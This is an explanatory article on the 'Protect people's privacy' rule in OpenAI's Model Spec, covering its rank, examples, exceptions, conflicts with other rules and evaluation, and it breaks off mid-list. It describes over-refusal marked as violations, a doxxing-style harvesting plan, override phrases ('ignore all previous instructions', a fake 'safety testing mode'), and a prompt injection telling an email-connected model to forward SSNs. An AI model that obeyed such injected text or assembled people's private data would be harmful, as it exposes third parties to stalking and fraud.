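# The "Protect People's Privacy" Rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

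## What is the Model Spec, and where does the privacy rule sit in it?

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes how it wants its AI models to behave. OpenAI published the first draft in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. The current version is dated 29 October 2026. The document has included a privacy rule since the first draft. The rule limits what the model may reveal about people but allows more discussion of public figures, such as elected officials.

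Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents like OpenAI's Model Spec, and that there is little independent guidance on how to write one.

### Purpose and status

The Spec covers the models behind all of OpenAI's products, including the API, which other businesses use to build the models into their own software. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives three aims: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent those models from causing serious harm, and to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage. The Spec exists largely to settle what the model should do when these aims conflict. They can conflict when a user asks for information about a third person, for example, because the answer the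 user wants may hurt that person.

Most of the October 2025 Model Spec consists of direct instructions to the model, with commentary for humans in separate blocks. Yet in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says the primary audience is human: its own employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. It reasons that publishing the behaviour it intends lets outsiders tell whether some odd behaviour is a fault or a choice, and gives them something definite to criticise. OpenAI also uses the text in training. When it released the first draft, it planned to give the Spec as guidelines to the researchers and trainers who carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It also planned to explore how far models could learn directly from the Spec.

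OpenAI does not present the Spec as an accurate description of its current models. The October 2025 version contains the statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and the company repeated the admission when it released the October 2026 version. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour somewhere between zero and three months ahead of the present. It gave several reasons for the gap:

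- Training can lag behind a revision of the text.
- Training can teach a model something that contradicts the Spec by accident.
- No training process covers every situation that real users produce.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

The problem of coverage seems especially difficult for privacy, because the right answer can depend on who is asking, whom they are asking about and what that person has already made public. The rule's wording is good evidence of what OpenAI intends, but finding out what the models do requires testing them.

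### The structure of May 2024

The first draft had three parts, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) sets out in order of increasing detail. At the top stood three broad objectives: assist the developer and end user, benefit humanity, and reflect well on OpenAI. Below them came six rules, meant to handle complicated cases and to keep the model safe and legal:

1. Follow the chain of command
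2. Comply with applicable laws
3. Don't provide information hazards (knowledge that is dangerous in itself)
4. Respect creators and their rights
5. Protect people's privacy
6. Don't respond with NSFW content (sexual or otherwise unsuitable for a workplace)

The remaining part contained ten default behaviours, such as assuming the user means well, asking a clarifying question when a request is unclear, and expressing uncertainty. These were templates for weighing one objective against another.

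Privacy's place among the rules mattered because the 2024 draft gave developers and users "all remaining power" only subject to those rules. They could change a default about tone or length, but they could not override the privacy rule.

### The five authority levels

OpenAI dropped this three-part layout in February 2025 and built the document around the chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the order as the platform (OpenAI itself), then the developer, then the user. Most of the text was guidelines that developers and users could override. At that stage OpenAI's fixed rules had the same rank as its system messages, which are instructions the company inserts into a conversation. The company separated the two in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it renamed the top level "root" and placed it above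 "system" to make clear which parts of the Spec nothing in a conversation can override.

That produced the five levels, which the October 2025 version defines as follows, from highest to lowest:

1. **Root.** Only OpenAI can issue these instructions, and only through the Spec and the detailed policies it contains. No system message, developer or user can override them. Most are prohibitions, on matters such as catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and breaking the law.
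2. **System.** Again only OpenAI can issue them, but it can do so in a system message as well as in the Spec or its policies. This lets the company vary a rule between products or between users, for instance by age.
3. **Developer.** These come from customers who build on the API. The Spec also contains some defaults at this level, which a developer can explicitly replace.
4. **User.** These come from the person using the product. The Spec's own user-level defaults hold until a user or developer explicitly asks for something else.
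5. **Guideline.** The Spec supplies these, and they give way even to a hint. If someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, that is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

Every section of the Spec therefore carries a label with one of these ranks, and the label on the privacy rule determines whether a developer or user can switch it off. Text that a user quotes, the contents of a web page, and the output of a program the model has called have no authority. If a web page contains a hidden command to send someone's details elsewhere, the model should treat the command as information about the page and carry on with what the user asked. OpenAI loosened this slightly in October 2025, saying that a relevant tool output may sometimes carry implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

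To apply the ordering, the model collects every instruction that might apply to a request. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranking one, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes. It follows the rest. Under the October 2025 version, the model should default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict.

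An example from the 2024 announcement still shows how the ranking works. A developer instructs the model to act as an algebra tutor for a 14-year-old and give hints without revealing the full solution. The pupil tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. Because the developer outranks the user, OpenAI wants the model to keep the pupil working through the problem step by step.

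OpenAI gives several reasons for writing detailed rules instead of relying on a capable model to work out good behaviour from a short instruction to be helpful and safe. It argues that intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make between people's interests, though it accepts that intelligence can replace detailed rules in a field like mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. It also argues that a one-line instruction would leave the public nothing to debate. Finally, it points out that the model has only the current conversation to work from, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or what will happen to the answer afterwards. This limitation matters for privacy because a request for someone's address can look much the same whether it comes from an old friend or a stalker.

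The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI can rely this heavily on a hierarchy of rules. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, his review of the February 2025 version, he warned that anyone with access to the top level could take full control of a system built this way and point it at any goal. He also thought that an approach to alignment made purely of duties and prohibitions would fail once models became capable enough. OpenAI partly conceded the second point in March 2026, when it wrote that not everything important about a model's behaviour will reduce to explicit rules, and that trust will increasingly depend on broader dispositions, including reasoning well about human values in context.

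### Versions

OpenAI's release notes confirm most of the dates below. They have no entry for the February 2025 version, so they may be missing other small revisions too.

- **8 May 2024.** First draft, with objectives, six rules and default behaviours.
- **12 February 2025.** New structure built on the chain of command, with "platform" as the top level.
- **12 September 2025.** "Platform" becomes "root" and moves above "system"; new principles for agents, meaning models that take actions as well as answer questions.
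- **27 October 2025.** Wider guidance on mental health, a new root-level section on respecting users' real-world ties, and the change on tool outputs.
- **18 December 2025.** New principles for users aged 13 to 17.
- **18 August 2026.** Clarifications on relationships with teenage users and on false premises, and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.
- **29 October 2026.** Guidance regrouped around five values; the model becomes "GPT" where earlier versions had "the assistant".

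The last of these is the largest reorganisation since February 2025. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that as models take more consequential actions they need to understand human intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement where their instructions are silent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the five:

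- **Faithfulness to human intent**, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them. The chain of command now belongs to this part of the document.
- **Harm minimisation** means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- **Honesty and transparency** means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
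- **Human agency** means leaving people better able to make sense of things and to decide and act on their own.
- **Care** means paying attention to the situation of everyone whom an action affects, keeping to social and professional norms, and producing dependable work.

The five core values did not replace the chain of command. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults which users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. He judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. In his view, the Spec is still a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's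 equivalent document for its Claude models emphasizes character.

Mowshowitz did notice a shift in how OpenAI explains the root level. The October 2025 version listed preventing physical harm and protecting the chain of command among its main purposes. The October 2026 version puts less emphasis on those and more on preventing violations of the law and the exposure of private personal information. Mowshowitz thinks the change is for the worse, though he adds that most of the key elements appear in both versions. The change makes privacy somewhat more prominent, since the subject of one of six rules in 2024 is now part of OpenAI's explanation for having unbreakable rules.

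### The rule, the privacy policy and the usage policies

The privacy rule governs what the model says and does about people, whether or not they have ever used an OpenAI product. It is easy to confuse with OpenAI's privacy policy, which governs how the company collects, uses and shares data about its users. The rule applies when someone asks ChatGPT for a neighbour's medical history. How long OpenAI keeps that conversation depends on the privacy policy and the company's conduct, not on what the model writes.

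ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from one conversation into later ones. The privacy policy covers how those details are stored, while the Model Spec covers whether the model should bring them up in front of someone else. The October 2026 version of the spec has a new subsection on using context and memories, which by Mowshowitz's account includes an instruction against giving away private information.

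In the "red-line principles" at the front of the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI itself also commits to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI and pledges that nobody should use its models for mass surveillance. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged a year later. They guide the company's approach to model behaviour and its related policies, whereas the privacy rule governs how the model handles a particular request.

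OpenAI's usage policies, by contrast, bind customers rather than the model, and the company can act against the account of someone who breaks them.

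## What does the rule tell the model to do, and how has its wording changed?

The privacy rule is only a few sentences long, with worked examples after it. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI writes that the model "must not respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people". This applies even to information that is already somewhere online. The remaining sentences add four points:

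- Whether something counts as private or sensitive "depends in part on context".
- For public figures, the model should be able to give information that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure".
- The model should give out a public official's office phone number but not their personal one, because of the "high expectation of privacy" around a personal number.
- When possible, the model should use citations to validate any personal data it provides.

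### Changes between versions

Readers should not assume that OpenAI used these same sentences in 2024, or that it uses them now. The rule's rank and the text around it have changed as follows:

| Version | Position of the privacy rule | Related text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | One of six rules | Developers and users have power only subject to the rules |
| 12 February 2025 | Platform level | Sensitive personal data counts as restricted content, which the model may transform but not supply |
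| 27 October 2025 | Root level | Example replies decline the private part of a request and offer something else |
| 29 October 2026 | Root-level rules now emphasise exposure of private personal information | A new section covers past conversations, memories and "contextual integrity" |

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024) called the 2024 draft "pretty solid" for a first attempt and focused largely on the difference between rules and defaults. Privacy was a rule, which is stricter than a default. His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the February 2025 version and lists "Protect people's privacy" among the platform rules, under the same title as in 2024.

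In September 2025 OpenAI adopted a new style of refusal called "safe completion", which it expected to make replies near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent, according to its release notes. The privacy examples of October 2025 fit that style. OpenAI reported no change to the privacy rule in its release notes for December 2025 and August 2026, though both updates included small edits that it did not list.

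The October 2026 version is harder to compare. Constantin describes its new sections without quoting the privacy rule, as does Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, an article on a German site for IT professionals. These accounts don't show whether the October 2025 sentences survive, but the current wording is in the published Spec. The close reading below uses the October 2025 text.

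### The rule's own examples

OpenAI illustrates the rule with three scenarios and marks some replies as compliant and others as violations.

In one example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The compliant reply gives the contact details of the mayor's office. OpenAI marks as a violation a reply that refuses by saying the model can't share private information, even about public figures. The user then says they meant the mayor's personal cell phone number. Now the model should decline, offer the office details again, and invite the user to explain why they want to get in touch so that it can help them through official channels. The model should not give out the personal number whatever the user's reason.

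Another user asks for a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, who specialise in residential property. The model should provide one, with contact information. Refusing in order to protect the privacy of "private individuals" is the violation in this example. OpenAI's title for the example, which refers to self-employed businesses and services, is a better guide to this result than the clause on public figures, because an estate agent in Plano is not a public figure in the way a mayor is. Estate agents advertise their phone numbers so that strangers will call them. The model may therefore freely share some private individuals' contact details.

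The remaining scenario is the most demanding. A user wants to approach the employees of a company called Acme about a business partnership. The user asks the model to gather a list of everyone who works there, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card information. OpenAI gives one compliant reply and two violations:

- In the compliant reply, the model declines to share home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers or credit card details, and suggests another way to start a conversation about a partnership. OpenAI's note adds that the reply leaves out private information even if it has leaked online.
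- One violation is a bare refusal. OpenAI says that it conflicts with the chain of command, presumably because the user had a legitimate aim that the model could have helped with.
- In the other violation, the model sets out a plan. It will collect employees' names from LinkedIn, write a script to generate likely email addresses, and send test messages to see which ones bounce. It will then look up home addresses in Chicago's property records and try to find the Social Security and credit card numbers.

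It is unclear whether the model may share work email addresses. The user asked for them, and the compliant reply doesn't list them among the things the model declines to share, which may mean the model can pass on addresses that Acme has published. But the plan that OpenAI marks as a violation includes guessing and testing addresses, and OpenAI does not say which steps of the plan would be wrong on their own.

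In these examples, the model declines the private part of a request and helps with the rest. This also qualifies the rule's opening sentence, where "must not respond", read literally, would mean silence or a flat refusal whenever a request touches private information. OpenAI treats needless refusal as an error in all three scenarios.

### Collecting, combining and monitoring

The rule's main sentence is about responding to requests, and by October 2025 OpenAI had not rewritten it to cover collecting or combining data. The Acme example partly covers these, because the plan it prohibits consists largely of gathering information from several places and attaching it to named people. Some of the steps use public sources, such as professional profiles and property records. The harm comes partly from combining them, since a list that joins names to home addresses is much more useful to a stalker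 than either source alone, and publishing it would be doxxing.

A larger gap is that neither the rule nor its examples deal with monitoring one person over time. For example, a user might ask an agent to check a former partner's public posts every morning and report where that person has been. The reports need not contain a phone number or an address. To refuse under the rule, the model would have to decide that the accumulated record of someone's movements is itself private or sensitive. That seems a reasonable reading of "depends in part on context", but the text does not require it. OpenAI's pledge against mass surveillance does not cover one person watching another.

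Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version adds a note that GPT should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This may close a privacy loophole by barring the model from handing a forbidden search to another agent and passing on the result.

### What counts as private or sensitive

OpenAI does not define "private" or "sensitive." The October 2025 examples show that personal phone numbers, home addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details qualify, but they do not mention medical conditions, sexual orientation, religion, immigration status, criminal records or a person's current location. Most readers would call at least some of these sensitive. A model presumably would too, but it would be relying more on general knowledge about privacy than on the Spec.

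Under the privacy rule, context helps determine whether information is private or sensitive. But the introduction to restricted content rules out "contextual" exceptions for sensitive personal data, such as those for informational or historical purposes. It makes an exception only for transforming material that the user has supplied.

These two statements can be reconciled, although they look inconsistent. Context can affect whether information falls under the rule. For example, an address may be a private home or the registered office of a business. Once the information falls under the rule, a good reason for wanting it makes no difference. A lawyer who needs to serve papers on someone at home would get the same answer as a person with a grudge. This disadvantages honest users, but the argument for it is that anyone can invent a good reason.

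The rule is firmer about information that is already online. Being able to find something does not make it fair to repeat, as the note on leaked data in the Acme example confirms. For public figures, the test is whether information is "generally public", which is stricter than whether it is available somewhere. An official's phone number on the city's website meets this test, but their personal number in a stolen database does not, even though it is also online. The rule gives no threshold for cases in between, such as old forum posts, court files and the listings of people-search companies.

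The sentence on citations gives the model one way to handle such cases. If the model has to cite a source for an official's number, the user can see whether the number comes from a government page or somewhere less reputable. A citation also makes it easier to notice when the model has confused two people with the same name. It does not by itself make disclosure acceptable, because the source could be a leaked database.

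### Public figures and private individuals

The October 2025 text does not define "public figure," and the only public figure in its examples is an elected mayor.

The first case involves a local official. Normally, the rule has the model give the official's office number and withhold the personal one. But a part-time councillor in a small town may have no office, and may list a personal mobile number on the council's website for residents to use. Following the instruction to withhold personal numbers would suggest refusing, but OpenAI's reason for it, a high expectation of privacy, hardly applies to a number that its owner has published for this purpose. Sharing the number with a citation to the council's page seems the better reading, especially given the estate agent example, but the model has to infer this. It also has to decide whether a teacher or a clerk in the planning department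 counts as a public figure merely because the public employs them.

A private person who briefly went viral is a harder case. Suppose millions of people have watched a video of a woman arguing with airline staff, and a user asks who she is and where she works. The rule clearly bars the model from giving her home address, whether or not she has become a public figure. It is less clear about her name and employer. If she counts as a public figure, these may be generally public by now, but sharing them might fail the requirement that disclosure be unlikely to cause harm, because naming her could still expose her to harassment. If she remains a private individual, the model has to decide whether a name and an employer are private information at all. The wording about availability online suggests that thousands of reposts do not settle the matter. The rule also doesn't specify whether someone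 who was briefly famous becomes private again after a few years.

If a president has announced a cancer diagnosis, the model can discuss it because the information is public and repeating it is unlikely to do further harm. A hospital record that nobody has reported on does not meet those conditions. If a newspaper obtains the record and every other outlet repeats the story, the diagnosis becomes generally public, but disclosing it may still hurt the patient. Many people would argue that voters are entitled to know whether a leader is fit for office. The rule has no clause on the public interest, so the model could only consider that argument as part of the "context" that determines whether the information is sensitive.

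A user might also ask whether a senator's long pauses suggest dementia. The privacy rule does not address such inferences, in which the model would make a new and possibly false claim about someone's health rather than disclose existing information.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why these cases are hard. In her article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argued that every setting, such as a hospital, a school or a friendship, has norms about how information should move, and that whether a flow of information violates privacy depends on whether it breaks those norms. She rejected the division of information into private facts, which deserve protection, and public facts, which do not.

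Describing a flow requires saying who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. Nissenbaum calls the terms of the flow the transmission principle, which might be confidentiality, consent, a sale or a legal duty. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, and the doctor may share this with a specialist for treatment. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the patient has good reason to object.

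The theory allows existing norms to be criticized. When a new technology changes a flow of information, the change counts at first as a violation. One then asks whether the new flow serves people's interests, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Nissenbaum applied this approach to public records that governments had put online. Anyone could already read these records at a courthouse, but making them all searchable from anywhere changed who was likely to see them and what people could do with them.

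The October 2025 rule matches Nissenbaum's theory on the most important point, that information does not lose its protection by being accessible. The examples fit her theory too. An estate agent publishes a phone number expecting customers to call it. Acme's employees gave their home addresses to other institutions for other reasons, and did not expect a stranger who wants a business partnership to receive them.

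However, the rule only partly matches Nissenbaum's theory. It depends on whom the information is about and what kind it is, but hardly on who receives it. The model gives the same answer to every user who asks for a personal phone number, although under Nissenbaum's theory a sister and a stranger are very different recipients. The rule's distinction between public figures and everyone else also resembles the public/private division she criticised. A simpler rule has practical advantages for a model that cannot verify who it is talking to, but the model will still sometimes refuse to share information when the person concerned would have welcomed it.

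The October 2026 version adds the recipient as a consideration, at least for information about the user. According to Cornelißen, the new section on context explicitly calls for "contextual integrity". Information that is appropriate in a private answer to the user may be inappropriate in an email, a Slack message or a shared document. In the Spec's example, a user tells the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. In Nissenbaum's terms, the information and its subject are unchanged, but the recipients are new and the user has not agreed to tell them.

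Under this section, the model also "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The privacy rule applied this principle to the web in October 2025, and the section extends it to memories, files and tool results. Before using something it knows, the model should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, has been misread, or will reach the wrong people. It should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred. When a matter is sensitive or unclear, it should state its assumption or ask. If a user asks how it used their context, it should answer fully and accurately.

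Cornelißen does not report whether contextual integrity also applies to requests about strangers, the main subject of the privacy rule. If it does, the model would have grounds to treat the daily report on a former partner's posts as a violation even though every post is public.

Mowshowitz had few objections to the new guidance on context. His main complaint about the October 2026 version as a whole was that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so teach little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems to have this problem, since hardly anyone would defend announcing a colleague's pregnancy in a status update. In a harder example, the user would ask for an email telling her manager why she cannot travel in the spring, when the reason is her pregnancy and she has not said whether the manager knows about it.

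## Can anyone override the rule, and what happens when it meets other rules?

No user or developer can override the privacy rule. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI labels the section "Root", the highest authority level. OpenAI could relax the rule only by rewriting the Spec or the detailed policies that belong to it.

### The rule's rank since 2024

Developers and users have never been able to override the rule. The first draft, from 2024, which the cloud company DaoCloud copied in its *Large Language Model Spec*, reserved rules for high-stakes situations where OpenAI considered the possible consequences unacceptable. The February 2025 version placed the rule at platform level in the chain of command. When OpenAI announced that version, it promised more freedom to explore controversial topics but said the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating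 personal privacy.

In September 2025 the rule moved from platform level to root level, which put it above OpenAI's own system messages. The October 2025 version illustrates this with a system message that announces a "safety testing mode" and tells the model to ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse the request that follows, which is for sexual content involving a minor. OpenAI's comment on the example covers every root-level rule, including this one.

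By October 2025, the 2024 rules on obeying the law and on erotica and gore were at system level, which is below root and lets OpenAI vary them between products or by the user's age. The privacy rule stayed at root, along with the rules on information hazards and creators' rights. OpenAI apparently saw no need to loosen the privacy rule for any of its own products.

Fairly strong but indirect evidence suggests that the rule is still at the root level in the October 2026 version. Mowshowitz compared the two texts and named only the principle on controlling side effects as having lost its root status. It would also be odd for OpenAI to newly emphasize "exposing private personal information" when explaining the root level if it had moved the privacy rule down. The section's label in the published Spec gives the definitive answer.

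Mowshowitz called the new emphasis "a bad change", but he did not argue for a weaker privacy rule. Describing a level differently does not change what any section requires, but it could affect close cases because, under the October 2025 version, the model should resolve ambiguities partly by considering the purpose behind higher-ranking instructions.

OpenAI's red-line commitment to safeguarding privacy has no rank, so it does not help the model choose between conflicting instructions. The commitment covers every deployment of OpenAI's models, including in software that other businesses build. But it refers to "individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI", which seems to mean the privacy of people using a model, whereas the privacy rule mostly protects people who are not in the conversation.

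### Transforming what the user supplies

The main exception to the rule concerns information the user already has. The October 2025 version allows the model to transform restricted content, including sensitive personal data, under these conditions:

1. The user must put the content itself into the conversation, for example by pasting text or attaching a file.
2. The user must ask for a limited transformation or analysis, such as translating, summarising, classifying or reformatting the content, or correcting its grammar.
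3. The model may use only material from the user's input. It may not add restricted content or work out missing parts.

A link or a title is not enough, because the model would have to fetch the content and could give the user private information they never had access to.

OpenAI makes the exception because transforming material adds little risk when the user already has it. Many simpler tools can translate text or check its spelling, and these tasks have legitimate uses, such as content moderation. The model should assume that the user has the right to share the material. OpenAI handles misuse through its terms of use and measures outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity, because the model often lacks the context to judge.

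In OpenAI's example, a user attaches an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a table with each person's name, class year and phone number. The model should produce the table, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. The numbers may well be personal ones that the model would decline to find for a stranger, but here it only copies them from the PDF into a table.

The answer changes if the model has to find the numbers itself. Suppose the directory contains only names and class years, and the user asks the model to add a phone number for each person. The transformation exception covers the names and years but not the numbers, so the ordinary privacy rule applies to those. The model should make the table, leave personal numbers out, and perhaps offer to add business numbers for graduates who advertise them. Other variations work out as follows:

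| What the user provides | What the user asks for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The full directory | A table of names, years and numbers | The model makes the table |
| A directory without numbers | The same table, with numbers from the web | The model makes the table without personal numbers |
| A link to the directory | A table of names, years and numbers | The exception does not apply |
| A scan with some digits missing | A table with the digits filled in | The model copies only what is legible |
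| The directory and a separate list of home addresses | One table combining them | Unclear |

In the last case, the user supplies all the information, which favours allowing the request. But combining the lists can itself do harm, as in the Acme example. OpenAI's argument about risk is also weaker here than for translation. Someone with thousands of leaked emails already has all the information in them, but may not have the time to find every mention of an illness, which a model could do in minutes by classifying the emails. The word "limited" may give the model grounds to refuse, but OpenAI does not define it.

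### The missing "good cause" exception

OpenAI states in the October 2025 version that there is "no 'good cause' exception" to its policies on restricted and sensitive content. The model should not supply new content of this kind, even for research that seems legitimate.

Suppose a journalist is about to publish an article accusing a landlord of fraud and wants the landlord's personal phone number to ask for a response. The model should withhold the number, even though contacting the landlord is good journalistic practice and would benefit the landlord too. It can instead find the landlord's business contact details and help write the questions. If the journalist has obtained leaked tenancy records, the model can summarise them under the transformation exception. The rule therefore restricts journalists much more when they are looking for private information than when they already have it.

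A process server, whose job is to deliver court papers, needs to know where a defendant lives. The purpose is lawful, and the defendant may be hiding to avoid the papers. The model can explain how to search official records, or how to ask a court to allow another method of delivery, but it should not provide the home address. Process servers had ways to find people long before chatbots existed, so the refusal mostly means they spend more time and money.

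The hardest case is a user who is hiding from an abusive former partner and asks where that partner lives now, so that they can avoid the area. An abuser looking for a victim could send the same message. The model can help with safety planning, explain protective orders and how to remove the user's own address from people-search sites, and suggest an advocate who can check the facts. But if the user needs the partner's address to stay safe, refusing to provide it could put them in danger.

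The argument for a firm rule is that the model cannot verify any of these stories. OpenAI makes the same argument elsewhere in the October 2025 text, where a user asks for political persuasion tailored to himself. It notes that if the model complied, anyone could get around the policy by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. If there were an exception for abuse victims, abusers would likewise learn what to say. A wrongful refusal is also easier to remedy than a wrongful disclosure, because the refused user can usually look elsewhere, but nobody can take back an address once an abuser has it.

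The case against a firm rule is that it burdens honest people and may not stop determined ones, who can pay a people-search company instead. A librarian or court clerk who heard the same stories could ask questions and use judgement. Capable models might do some of this too, particularly when the user provides documents.

The firm rule seems right for home addresses and personal phone numbers, because a mistake can be fatal and people usually have other legitimate options. It is harder to defend for less dangerous facts, such as where someone used to work. In those cases, it may be best for the model to classify the information as not sensitive in context, so that no exception to the rule is needed.

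### Conflicts with other instructions

**Helpfulness.** Under the October 2025 version, the model should assume that users mean well and refuse a request only when the chain of command requires it. OpenAI names sensitive personal data as one of the limits on this approach, so the privacy rule takes priority, but only for the private part of a request. When someone wants prohibited help with a permissible goal, the model should decline that help and suggest another way to reach the goal. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the model instead offers to help appeal the insurer's decision.

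The principle about preventing imminent harm also has the root label in the October 2025 version, so neither it nor the privacy rule outranks the other. Suppose a user's friend has sent what looks like a suicide note and stopped replying, and the user asks the model to find the friend's home address for an ambulance. Under the privacy rule, the model should not provide the address, but under the other principle it should try to prevent the death. When two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction, which here would mean not providing the address.

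Even if the model doesn't provide the address, it can urge the user to call emergency services immediately, help them list what they know about the friend's whereabouts, and suggest contacting relatives. OpenAI's examples of preventing harm are mostly warnings and advice of this kind. When a user reports someone lingering outside their home, the model should tell them to call for help, and OpenAI considers it overstepping for the model to contact the police itself. On this reading, preventing harm rarely requires the model to disclose anything, so the two principles conflict less often than they first seem to.

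Still, a default to inaction suits emergencies poorly, because delay can be the main danger. The default probably does little harm where emergency services work well, since they can often locate a phone, and an address from the web may be years out of date. It could do more harm elsewhere. Users cannot override the default by insisting that a life is at stake, because under the October 2025 version, the model should not let moral arguments from lower-ranking sources affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles.

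Suppose a developer tells the model that it works for a people-search company and should return the home address, phone number and relatives of anyone a customer names. The model should not comply, because the privacy rule is at root level, which outranks developer instructions. OpenAI gives a close parallel in which a developer tells a library assistant that it can output any book in full. The model still refuses to reproduce a book, because the rule on creators' rights is also at root level, and it offers a summary instead. The people-search assistant could similarly offer business contact details and explain how people can remove their listings.

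The company may be able to get around this. The Spec sometimes uses "user" to mean "user or developer", so the transformation exception arguably covers material that a developer supplies. The company could paste a person's record from its own database into the developer message and ask the model to turn it into a readable profile, without the model adding any new information. If the model instead searched the database with a tool, it would be retrieving the private information itself, and the exception would not clearly apply. The customer would receive the same profile either way, so OpenAI's usage policies, which bind the company, seem better suited to this problem than a rule about what the model writes.

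In October 2025, the instruction to comply with applicable laws was at system level, one step below the privacy rule. A law can therefore require the model to withhold more than the privacy rule does, such as someone's old criminal record. The model must then tell the user what type of information it left out and why, without revealing it. A developer who claims that local law requires disclosure would have a weaker case, because the privacy rule outranks both the developer and the instruction on laws.

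### Earlier conversations and connected tools

The privacy rule mainly concerns information a user asks the model to find. The October 2026 section "Consider context carefully" covers information the model already has, including from connected tools such as an email account. Who will see the information presumably matters as much for other people's details as for the user's own. If a user told the model her sister's new address last month and now asks for a reminder, repeating it to her reveals nothing new. Including it in a group message would be different, unless she asks for that and her sister would expect it.

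Cornelißen reports that, under the same section, the model should not treat a remembered one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. If someone once asked for a frank email about a colleague's illness, the model should not assume that later emails may mention it. Preferences the model infers can never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. So if a developer tells a workplace assistant to keep health information out of reports, the model cannot include any just because it thinks the user would like it.

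The model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. Otherwise, a user who regrets sharing a friend's secret and asks the model to forget it could wrongly believe that the information was gone. Mowshowitz adds that the model should, where possible, use remembered details silently or naturally. This makes conversation smoother, but it can make it harder for a user to notice that a private detail has influenced a draft. The model's duty to answer questions about how it used context only partly solves this problem, because the user has to suspect something before asking.

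A model with connected tools can also leak information through its actions. In one October 2025 example, a user pastes in an article containing a hidden instruction to search their email for "SSN" and forward the results to a stranger. The model should point out the instruction and wait for confirmation. In another, a user gives their Social Security number while asking about a tax credit, and a website suggests putting the number into a web address to check eligibility. The model should not visit that address, because doing so could expose the number.

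The second example comes from the principle on controlling side effects, which OpenAI moved from root to user level in October 2026, so users can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regretted the move, although the answer he got from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, was that it changed little in practice, given what users could already do. For privacy, the change makes most sense where the data belongs to the user, who may reasonably accept some risk with their own number. It doesn't let them waive the privacy rule for a friend whose details are in their inbox.

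The model also can't tell whether that friend agreed to have their details stored. Cornelißen advises teams that use ChatGPT's memory to set their own policy on what goes into it, and to keep other people's personal data out.

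## Do OpenAI's models follow the rule, and does it protect people?

OpenAI enforces the privacy rule mainly through training. In an August overview of its safeguards, OpenAI (2025) says it fine-tunes its models to reject requests for private or sensitive personal information, even if the information is online. It also uses red-teaming, in which experts inside and outside the company try to make a model misbehave, and uses what they find in further training. People can ask OpenAI to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs.

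OpenAI also tries to keep personal data from reaching the model. It says it leaves out websites that mainly collect personal data, removes duplicate text, and runs a tool called Privacy Filter over training data. When it released a preview of the tool, OpenAI said it wanted models to "learn about the world, not about private individuals". The tool masks details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, but is meant to leave public ones unmasked, such as the official address of a business.

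OpenAI claims state-of-the-art precision for Privacy Filter. Precision is the share of masked items that were personal, so it doesn't measure how much personal data the tool misses or how the finished model responds when asked for someone's address.

### Compliance scores

In February 2025, OpenAI published its first results on how well its models follow the Spec. It tested them on prompts that models helped write and human experts reviewed, and it released those prompts. OpenAI reported a significant improvement over its best system of May 2024, and attributed most of it to better alignment and some to changes in the Spec.

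A fuller test followed in March 2026. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 short conversations that test 225 important clauses of the Spec. Researchers reviewed every prompt by hand. The grading works as follows:

1. The model being tested replies to the conversation.
2. GPT-5 Thinking reads the reply alongside the Spec and a short note on what compliance means in that case.
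3. It scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the median counts.
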